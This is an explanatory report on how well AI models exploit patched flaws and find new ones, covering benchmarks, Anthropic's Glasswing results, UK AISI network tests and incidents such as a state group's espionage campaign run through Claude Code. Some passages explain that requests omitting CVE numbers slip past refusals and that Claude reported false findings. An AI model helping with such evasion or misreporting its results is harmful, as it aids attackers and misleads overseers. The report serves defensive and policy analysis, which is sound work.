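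The benchmark also has levels that give the model more or less information. With the code alone, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws. Adding a description of the flaw raised this to about 9%, and adding the crash location and the patch raised it much further. The best score on the main task in the CyberGym paper was 22%. Newer models do far better. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's successor, is built from 920 flaws and also tests discovery and patching.

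*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max no information about each flaw beyond its patch. The agent crashed the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in 56 of 100 cases. On average, an attempt took 19 minutes and cost about $4, including failures.

Most models still rarely produced exploits in the spring of 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic's models did on three tests that measure more than whether a model can cause a crash. One is Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, which gives a model the patch and a description for each of 41 fixed flaws in the V8 engine and leaves the engine's defences on. The table shows the number of flaws for which each model reached a given rung in the main version of the test, counting the best of three attempts.

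| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the engine | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 |

The models differ by less than a factor of two on the first rung. Only Mythos Preview reached the last rung, except that GPT-5.5 did so for one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own command-line tool. Anthropic's figure of 21 flaws for Mythos Preview includes a second version of the test, in which the software prompts the model to keep going. Each attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. With three attempts at each of the 41 flaws, that is roughly $1,400 per flaw exploited, well below Google's $10,000 bounty.

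The second test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is larger and in one respect easier. It gave models 898 patched flaws, each with a description and an input that already triggers it, and allowed two hours per flaw. With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. When the researchers repeated the successful cases with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120. The larger figures are therefore a poor guide to what would work against a well-configured machine. The smaller figures may be somewhat low, because Mythos Preview was still solving new cases after two hours when it had more time.

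The third test, SCONE-bench, uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million from 12 contracts that real thieves had robbed in 2026, about 75% more than the next-best model. The model has to find each flaw as well as exploit it, so the result combines both skills.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the Firefox experiment in which Opus 4.6 had produced two exploits, and Mythos Preview produced 181. That figure counts successful attempts, many of them presumably on the same few flaws, not separate ways into Firefox. The target was a stand-in for one part of the browser, without its outer defences. Even so, Mythos Preview routinely succeeded at a task its predecessor had almost never managed.

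### Eighteen Firefox patches and 21 Windows patches

The two-part n-day study by Xiao and colleagues, from June 2026, comes closest to what an attacker does on the day a patch appears.

For Firefox, they took 18 security patches to the browser's JavaScript engine, all public for at least 90 days. The model worked on an isolated computer without internet access. It received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and runnable versions of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the test that Mozilla's programmers had written for each fix, because it might have shown how to trigger the flaw. They also withheld the public advisory and the original finder's report.

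Each of six Claude models had three attempts per patch. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one. Mythos Preview produced one for 14 of the 18 patches, Opus 4.8 for 11 and the older Opus 4.5 for two. Mythos Preview's first crash took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took under 40 minutes. In a separate run of 50 attempts per patch, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven patches, while Opus 4.8 did so on only one.

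The models then tried to turn their crashes into exploits. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file the engine should never be able to reach and, again, failed on the patched version. Mythos Preview built eight, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none.

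The Windows half used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that were patched in January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended. Each flaw lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Each model received the compiled programs from before and after the patch, a machine-made reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed, Microsoft's advisory, and a live copy of Windows to experiment on. To grade an attempt, the researchers rebuilt the model's code and ran it from an ordinary account on a fresh machine, and a second model checked for cheating.

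Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. Opus 4.8 managed 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 managed 13 each. Mythos Preview also used eight of the flaws to take full control, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. No other model took full control, though Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts.

In its advisories, Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. It took full control using one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. An organisation that patches the "likely" flaws first is relying on a judgement about which flaws human experts would find worth exploiting.

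Xiao and colleagues compare these hours with the time patches take to arrive. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that is probably faster than most organisations' own arrangements, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11. The 19-day median wait for a Firefox release is also far longer than the roughly 12 hours Mythos Preview needed for its eight exploits. The Firefox comparison is a reconstruction, because the experiments took place months after the patches. The models also received a build of the engine from the release that contained the fix. That build did not exist on the first day, so an attacker in a hurry would have had to compile the fixed version from Mozilla's public source code.

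### How far the results carry

An attacker would still have to do a lot of work to use the Firefox exploits. They work on the JavaScript engine running by itself, but in the full browser another barrier separates that engine from the rest of the computer. The Windows exploits work only if the attacker is already on the machine. The study doesn't cover choosing victims, delivering the exploit to them or avoiding detection, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge take time and resources. They also switched off Anthropic's safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a customer could get them to do.

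The study's conclusion goes beyond its data when it describes a lone operator who turns a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise". In the experiments, fewer than half of the patches became exploits, and the Firefox exploits took half a day. Professionals also set up the test machines, prepared the reconstructed code and checked the results. Carlini and colleagues better support the claim about expertise. They report that Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit one evening and had a working one the next morning, although this is an anecdote about the company's own staff.

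The historical comparison is also weaker than it looks. Xiao and colleagues use the 59 days between the patch and the WannaCry attack to show how slow the work used to be, but WannaCry's exploit existed before the patch, so nobody had to derive it. The Mandiant figures are a fairer baseline, although they record when attacks began, not how many hours of labour they took. Measuring uplift properly would require giving the same patches to human experts with ordinary tools, and none of these studies did that. Carlini and colleagues say the work has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. If they are right, AI saves a lot of time whichever baseline one picks.

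A model may also do well on an old flaw because it read about that flaw during training. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, but in a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs. The Windows half of the n-day study avoids this problem because of its dates.

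In *Aftershock* (November 2026), Shehada and Qian removed several of the other limits by using only publicly available models, keeping a phone's normal defences on and requiring each attack to start from an ordinary Android app. Of 152 published flaws in the Linux kernel, on which Android is built, their system could trigger 38 from an app and produced working exploits for 17. The exploits took control of real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones in 12 of 14 trials. Successful cases took a median of 14.3 hours and cost a median of $321, not counting the time and money spent on failures.

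The fixes for these flaws reached the Pixel phones a median of 181 days after they became public in Linux. That median comes from only eight combinations of flaw and phone, but a better sample is unlikely to close such a wide gap between half a year and 14 hours. As with the hospital, the delay used to be tolerable because few people could exploit it. An attacker would still have to persuade somebody to install the app.

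### Requests without a marker

The inputs to these tests matter as much to the dispute about refusals as the results do. The table lists the inputs that identified which flaw the model should attack.

| Test | What identified the flaw | CVE number or advisory? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | CVE description | Yes | 13 of 15 exploited |
| Lee and Brumley | CVE number, description, patch | Yes | 18 of 41 exploited |
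| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Patch, advisory | Yes | 8 of 21 exploited |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Patch, component, severity rating | No | 8 of 18 exploited |
| Pu and colleagues | Patch | No | 56 of 100 crashed |
| Shehada and Qian | Patch and the programmers' note on it | No | 17 of 152 exploited |

In 2024 GPT-4 needed the CVE description to attack a known flaw, but by 2026 a few changed lines of code could take its place. Shehada and Qian selected patches that had CVE numbers but gave the agent only the patch and the note that came with it. An attacker can therefore leave the flaw's number, its nickname and any associated malware out of the request and lose little. A model may not even need the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report from someone whose agents found an exploit before the patch was public, "just by knowing roughly what it was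 about". That is one person's experience, and it overlaps with the search for unknown flaws.

These results are limited as evidence about refusals because the researchers openly asked for a crash or an exploit, even though they didn't name the flaw. Wang and colleagues tested such open requests with safeguards on in the ExploitGym study. OpenAI's default filters stopped all of GPT-5.5's attempts, 88.2% of them before the model had taken any action, and the rest got no further than looking around. The tasks didn't require naming a malware family, so the filters must have responded to something else, perhaps the stated goal or the activity itself. Unlike the researchers, however, an attacker would try to hide what they were doing.

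How much an attacker has to hide depends on the stage of the attack they want help with. An engineer at a phone company who has to decide whether an old kernel needs a particular fix will paste in the same patch as an attacker, and will also ask whether their version is affected and how to trigger the fault to make sure. Shehada and Qian recommend this use to maintainers. Going from the crash to full control looks less like maintenance, but defenders have reasons to do that too, since a finished exploit settles arguments about how serious a flaw is. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that they might have dismissed as unexploitable from the code alone, until the model's exploit showed that the usual protections didn't apply to it.

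The measurements support one half of the case for concentrating on known flaws and weaken the other. They make it more plausible that old flaws will do a lot of damage, because exploits that used to require a scarce expert now cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google has already found a tool built to produce such exploits. The measurements also show that an attacker can get the most useful help with a request that contains no marker. Among known flaws, the model adds most when no exploit is public, as with about a third of the ransomware-linked flaws that VulnCheck counted for 2025.

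## Measuring what AI adds to the search for unknown flaws

A patch shows an attacker which few lines of code to read. Without one, the attacker has to search the whole program, which for a browser or an operating system means millions of lines. The argument for concentrating on new flaws depends on how much AI helps with that search. People who make the argument often merge three claims: that AI finds more flaws, that it finds worse flaws, and that it lets people with little skill cause a catastrophe. The evidence is strong for the first claim, mixed for the second, and still thin for the third.

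### Why some flaws survive for decades

To find the mistake in the hypothetical file-transfer server, someone has to notice that one routine out of thousands uses a number from an outsider without checking it. The searcher guesses what the programmer assumed, works out whether an outsider can reach that code, and tests the guess on the running program. Many suspicious lines turn out to be harmless, for instance because code elsewhere already rejects the bad value.

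Programmers have automated part of this work with fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzzer doesn't need to understand the code, and a crash is clear evidence of a mistake. But it finds only the mistakes that its inputs trigger. FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, contained a mistake that matters only when a single frame consists of tens of thousands of pieces. Ordinary video uses a handful per frame, so a fuzzer that alters ordinary videos is unlikely to produce such a frame. Carlini and colleagues trace the vulnerability to a change made in 2010. Fuzzing and human review missed it for 16 years, until Claude Mythos Preview found it.

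Other mistakes never cause a crash. For example, a website's password-reset page might check that a reset code is genuine, but not that it belongs to the account whose password is about to change. Anyone with an account could then take over anyone else's, while the program ran exactly as written. This is a logic error, a gap between what the code does and what it is meant to do. A fuzzer has nothing to detect here. A language model can often tell from the code what a login page is supposed to do, and notice that it does something else. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found several ways around logins, some of which gave a stranger administrator rights. The details stayed secret because no maker had yet patched any of the flaws.

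Logic errors are also harder to confirm than memory errors. A standard tool can almost flawlessly detect memory errors, in which a program reads or writes where it shouldn't. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 memory errors that an earlier model had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. To confirm a logic error, a person usually has to decide whether the programmer intended the behaviour. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors partly for this reason, so its published finds provide less evidence about logic errors.

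### From one flaw in SQLite to thousands

Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite in October 2024, after Google's researchers gave it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes that remained. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release. Google then tried to find the same flaw with a fuzzer and failed after 150 hours of processor time.

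The US defence research agency DARPA tested the idea on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, where teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152. Teams combined language models with fuzzers and other older tools, so the result does not isolate what the models contributed.

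Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos Preview in April 2026 was much simpler. Each copy of the model worked in a container that held a program and its source code and had no internet access. The researchers asked it in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw and ran the program to test it. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a report with a proof of concept. To keep hundreds of copies from finding the same flaw, the researchers assigned each a different file. They began with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws, such as those that handle data from the internet. A final copy reviewed the reports and discarded the trivial ones.

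The model cannot have read about unknown flaws during training, as it may have done with old ones.

The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had been there for 27 years and let an outsider crash a machine over the network. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, or a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

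### More flaws

Project Glasswing, the programme that gives selected defenders access to the model, began with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. By then the first partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the programme's total flaws found at 129,000 or more by October.

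Outsiders can check only a small part of this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public ledger covers only the flaws the company itself reports to open-source projects. The ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

Public records do show a rise in reported flaws, however. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs of 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI doubts that a better model explains the whole rise, because spending also rose, with Glasswing providing up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

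The total number of flaws each model finds doesn't show which model searches better. Suppose a company pays for 100 searches of its code with an older model and finds 10 flaws, then a month later pays for 1,000 searches with a new model and finds 60. The new model found six times as many flaws but fewer per search, perhaps because the easy flaws were already gone.

There are signs that older models were already good at finding unknown flaws. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it if somebody has already picked out the right piece of code. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they received Mythos Preview's results. Of the five problems the model reported, one was a genuine vulnerability,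 and it was minor. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic releases too little for anyone to check.

Schneier probably overstates it. Anthropic also ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, which at least holds the number of searches constant. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and the new Mythos Preview produced 595. If these figures are right, the new model found a little over twice as many crashes per search, a much smaller gain than the tenfold increases that partners reported. Anthropic was testing its own models, however, and a single search with the new one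 may have cost more.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, has provided outside evidence on later models. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days that the older model had missed. Some challenges could also be solved with known flaws, so the score does not measure only the discovery of new ones. Experts' predictions seem to be only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model, since GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges Irregular had rated "Hard" but only 30% of those it had rated "Medium".

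AI finds more flaws whether the cause is better models or bigger budgets. But the cause matters a good deal to a developer considering restricting one model. If older, freely available models would find most of the same flaws given enough money, the restriction prevents less.

### Worse flaws

News about Mythos Preview often led with the age of the flaws. A flaw's age shows how many people missed it but doesn't measure what an attacker can do with it. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine, which could be expensive for the owner but doesn't give the attacker control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues think the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit.

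Some of the other finds were also severe. A 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system gave complete control of certain servers to anyone who could reach them over the internet. Mythos Preview found it and wrote the exploit with no help after the first request. It also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. That flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

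The model also failed to exploit some of the flaws it found. It found many memory flaws in the Linux kernel, some of which an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans, it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did succeed when the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine, usually by combining two to four flaws. It also found a memory flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

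Most of the other findings have only a severity rating, and the rating depends on who gives it. In April, contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this to more than a thousand further critical flaws. Later checks were less favorable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) followed what happened to reports sent to curl by Anthropic's newer scanning service, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

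| Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contractors, April | 198 reports | 89% the same rating as the model's |
| Mostly outside security firms, May | 1,752 flaws the model rated high or critical | 90.6% real, 62.4% high or critical |
| Software maintainers, September | Flaws with both ratings | Model rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |
| curl's maintainers, November | 34 reports | 19 rejected, 6 low severity, 9 undecided |

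The September figures imply that maintainers agreed with at most 56% of the model's high and critical ratings. Maintainers know best whether an attacker can reach a piece of code, but they may play down flaws in their own work. Even at the May rate, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 serious flaws from its open-source scan alone. So AI has found many serious flaws, but the model's own ratings overstate the number. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite human researchers but saw no entirely new class of flaw.

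Rating each flaw separately can also understate the danger. Two of the Glasswing partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noted that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit. Here the model's skill at exploiting flaws matters more than its skill at finding them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points is consistent with this. Mythos Preview found about twice as many mild crashes as the older models, but it also took full control of ten fully patched programs, which the older models had not done once. A model that is better at exploiting flaws makes existing flaws more dangerous, even if it finds none that are more severe on their own.

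### A network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The journalist Quinn reported at the time that AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed a network test too, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

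AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The earlier networks contained a weak path for the model to find, but the builders put no such path in Zero Energy. The models' only instruction was to obtain the main administrator's credentials for the fictional company's research division. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

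*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was on duty to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. The machines had no patches from September 2026 or later. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines.

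The absence of defenders probably matters most. An alert security team would have a long time to notice an intruder who needs 15 hours, and Zero Energy did not test whether these models could stay hidden. Irregular did test evasion, and found GPT-6 Astra no better at it than its predecessor, with scores of 52% and 51%.

Zero Energy does not show how many new flaws a model can find either, because a route through a network may combine careless settings, old flaws and new ones. But the models did do original research. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. The outcome was also serious, since NotPetya spread through well-patched companies using stolen administrators' passwords.

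In Irregular's tests, however, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the "Elite" challenges, and its attacks failed against fully hardened targets. These findings are compatible with the earlier result, because Irregular tested the model against particular products, whereas a network contains many products and connections between them, any of which may be set up badly.

### People with little skill

Greg Otto, a reporter who describes himself as better with words than with code, used two free AI models to see whether he could find a vulnerability (*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). He had ruled out abandoned software, where a flaw would matter to nobody, and operating systems such as Linux, which thousands of researchers already examine. One of the models suggested active, trusted software between those extremes, and he chose a WordPress add-on with more than 40,000 installations.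 He followed the model's instructions without knowing what many of the terms meant, and within six hours he had found, tested and reported a flaw. A security company confirmed it a day later, and it received a CVE.

A novice with ordinary models can now find one kind of flaw that used to take training to find. But Otto is a single case, and people who try this and find nothing seldom write articles about it. He also searched WordPress add-ons, where flaws are plentiful; he cites a figure that add-ons account for more than 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities. An attacker can exploit the flaw he found only by tricking a logged-in administrator's browser into making a change, and he doubts that it will become the next big security emergency.

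Anthropic's engineers without security training got much further than Otto, waking up to a working exploit, but they had Mythos Preview and a company full of experts. Zero Energy is stronger evidence about skill than either story, even though no novice took part, because AISI gave the models only an objective. A person's skill matters less when they have less to contribute, and in principle anyone who can state a goal could have typed the same objective.

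A catastrophe requires more than the models did in these tests, none of which asked a model to build or release anything that spreads by itself, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. AISI also did not measure how much the models it tested would help a human attacker. A direct test would have untrained people use a model with its safeguards on to attack a network that defenders are actively protecting. Until someone runs that test, the claim about unskilled people and catastrophe extrapolates from what models do alone, with safeguards off, in networks that professionals have prepared for them.

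Safeguards complicate the extrapolation. With safeguards on, a novice could not simply repeat the Zero Energy result. But nobody can enforce a developer's refusals on open models that people run on their own computers, and AISLE's result suggests that even small open models have some ability to recognise serious flaws.

### Whether defenders can search first

The usual reply is that defenders can run the same search before attackers do. Carlini and colleagues point to fuzzers as a precedent. When researchers first used fuzzers on a large scale, people worried that the tools would help attackers, and they did. But fuzzers are now a routine part of securing open-source software, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have. Anthropic designed Glasswing on the same reasoning, to give the makers of important software a head start before similar models became widely available.

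In the best example so far, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla has argued AI could eventually end the era of zero-days.

How much AI helps a program's makers block an attacker depends on how many of the same flaws both would find. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws. Its makers use an AI model to find and fix 20, and an attacker with a similar model would also have found 20. If each side finds flaws at random, the makers will have fixed only about 4 of the attacker's 20, leaving 16 the attacker can still use. If similar models tend to find the same flaws, the makers may have fixed almost all 20.

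VulnCheck reports that the number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, and treats this as a failure of the project. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own search. But if VulnCheck is right that other people are finding the same flaws, the overlap helps defenders who fix flaws quickly and makes unfixed flaws more dangerous, since an attacker may be among those people.

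Many flaws remain unfixed. By late May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Most of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck found 217 fixes among 37,966 findings in the ledger at the start of November. The ledger probably undercounts fixes. Garrity had noticed in September that it showed 202 while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws at the end of November, which is still only about one in eight.

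Companies that own their code can patch it faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic scanning tool used the generally available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. The head start is therefore most useful to organisations like Mozilla, which can search their own code, fix it and send the update straight to users, and least useful where a few unpaid people maintain a library that thousands of products contain.

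Each fix also makes the flaw public, turning it into an n-day, and Mythos Preview needed only hours to turn some patches into exploits. Everyone who updates promptly is safer than before, but a hospital that takes months to install patches may be in more danger than it was when nobody knew about the flaw.

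## Checking what attackers have done with AI

In nearly all of these tests, professionals set up the model and gave it a target. An attacker has to get access to a model, choose victims and avoid detection, and may find that a stolen password works as well as a new exploit. Attackers could therefore have much less use for the models' best abilities than the test scores suggest.

Public evidence of what attackers have done with AI comes from a handful of incidents, most of them described mainly by the company that discovered them. Each incident fits one of the four cases set out at the start (a reused exploit, a new exploit for a patched flaw, an unknown flaw, or a new attack chain from known parts), though some fit more neatly than others.

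### Espionage with ordinary tools

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed someone using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

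A person began each attack by entering a target. Software the group built then divided the job into small tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude, and kept track of the results so that work could resume days later. The model mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. People approved the move from finding weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what data to take. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed and volume of the requests, which reached several per second.

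The tools were overwhelmingly open-source programs that professional security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The code the group wrote itself mainly connected these tools to the model. GTG-1002 therefore belongs with the new attack chains, though it fits imperfectly. Anthropic names no CVE, and in its worked example the model finds a flaw in a target's systems and writes an exploit for it. A mistake on a company's own website may be unknown to everyone, including the company, so some parts of the chain may have been new. But the flaw in the example is a common type, and Anthropic stresses that the group relied little on advanced exploits.

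The campaign was dangerous because the model replaced so much skilled labour. In the worked example, the model took one to four hours to get from the first scan to a foothold in the network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. At that ratio, one person could in principle run 24 to 30 break-ins at once. Without the model, an intelligence agency could still have attacked 30 organisations with free tools, but it would have needed many more trained people. Patching any single flaw would not have stopped the campaign, because the model could look for another way in.

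The 80 to 90% figure does not measure uplift, because network scanners already did a lot of this work without people, and Anthropic does not compare the campaign with what the same group achieved before it had Claude. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so somebody had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle has probably shrunk, since newer models completed AISI's hardest network a year later when given only an objective.

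### A zero-day that Google found first

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Several prominent criminal groups were planning a mass attack together. Google's analysts found that one of their exploits targeted an unreported flaw in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web browser. The exploit got past the program's second login check, the kind that asks for a code from a phone. Google told the program's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

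The main evidence for AI authorship is how the exploit was written. The script contained long explanatory notes like those in a programming tutorial, very regular formatting, and a severity score that appears to be invented. Google Threat Intelligence Group has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not believe the model was Google's Gemini.

Those clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw. The script would probably look much the same if a criminal had spotted the flaw and asked a chatbot to write the code. Google also points out that the flaw was a logic error, an exception in the code that contradicted the login rule. An AI could plausibly have found such an error, but people were finding logic errors long before language models existed. Google may know more than it has published.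 Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said there were "good reasons" for withholding details, according to The Signal's *Google: Criminal hackers used AI to find, weaponize software flaw* (2026).

The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. This is less of a limitation than it sounds, because criminals have plenty of leaked passwords, which a second login check is meant to make useless. The exploit would have left organisations that use such a check as exposed as Colonial Pipeline, which had none on the account its attackers used.

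Hultquist also said that other zero-days developed with AI are "probably out there", and that governments are probably doing what criminals do. He may well be right, but the May findings on governments show only that they are interested. One group, which Google calls UNC2814, used Gemini to look for flaws in router software and file-transfer programs. Others tried giving a model more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases to help it recognise similar mistakes in new code. Google does not report a working zero-day from either effort.

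### Published flaws in bulk

Google also saw a group called APT45 use AI to work through published flaws on a large scale. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes APT45 as a North Korean military group and says it tested thousands of exploits. Google itself makes a smaller claim, that the group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check proof-of-concept exploits. Many of those prompts may have concerned the same exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks APT45 built a better stock of exploits than it practically could have without AI, but gives no figure for the improvement and does not link the stock to any particular attack.

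The APT45 case mostly involves reused exploits, and it weakens the argument that a refusal achieves nothing once an exploit is free to download. Public exploit code often fails, so someone who downloads a hundred exploits has to find out which ones work and against which versions, and may have to repair the rest. A model that does this quickly helps an attacker even though every flaw is public. Of the documented cases, this one is also the closest to an attacker asking for help with a particular CVE, although a company's security staff also have good reasons to ask about CVEs and test exploits.

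By November 2026 Google had found a system, exploit_agent, that did not need a public exploit. This is the patch-to-exploit tool mentioned earlier. It continuously compares widely used software before and after each patch, works out what the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The laboratory experiments on Firefox and Windows patches had tested the middle part of this process, but here somebody had connected it to real targets.

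Google's researchers found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the server also held stolen data, and that the operator seemed especially interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google inferred from Russian comments in the code that the operator spoke Russian, but it did not name a group or a government.

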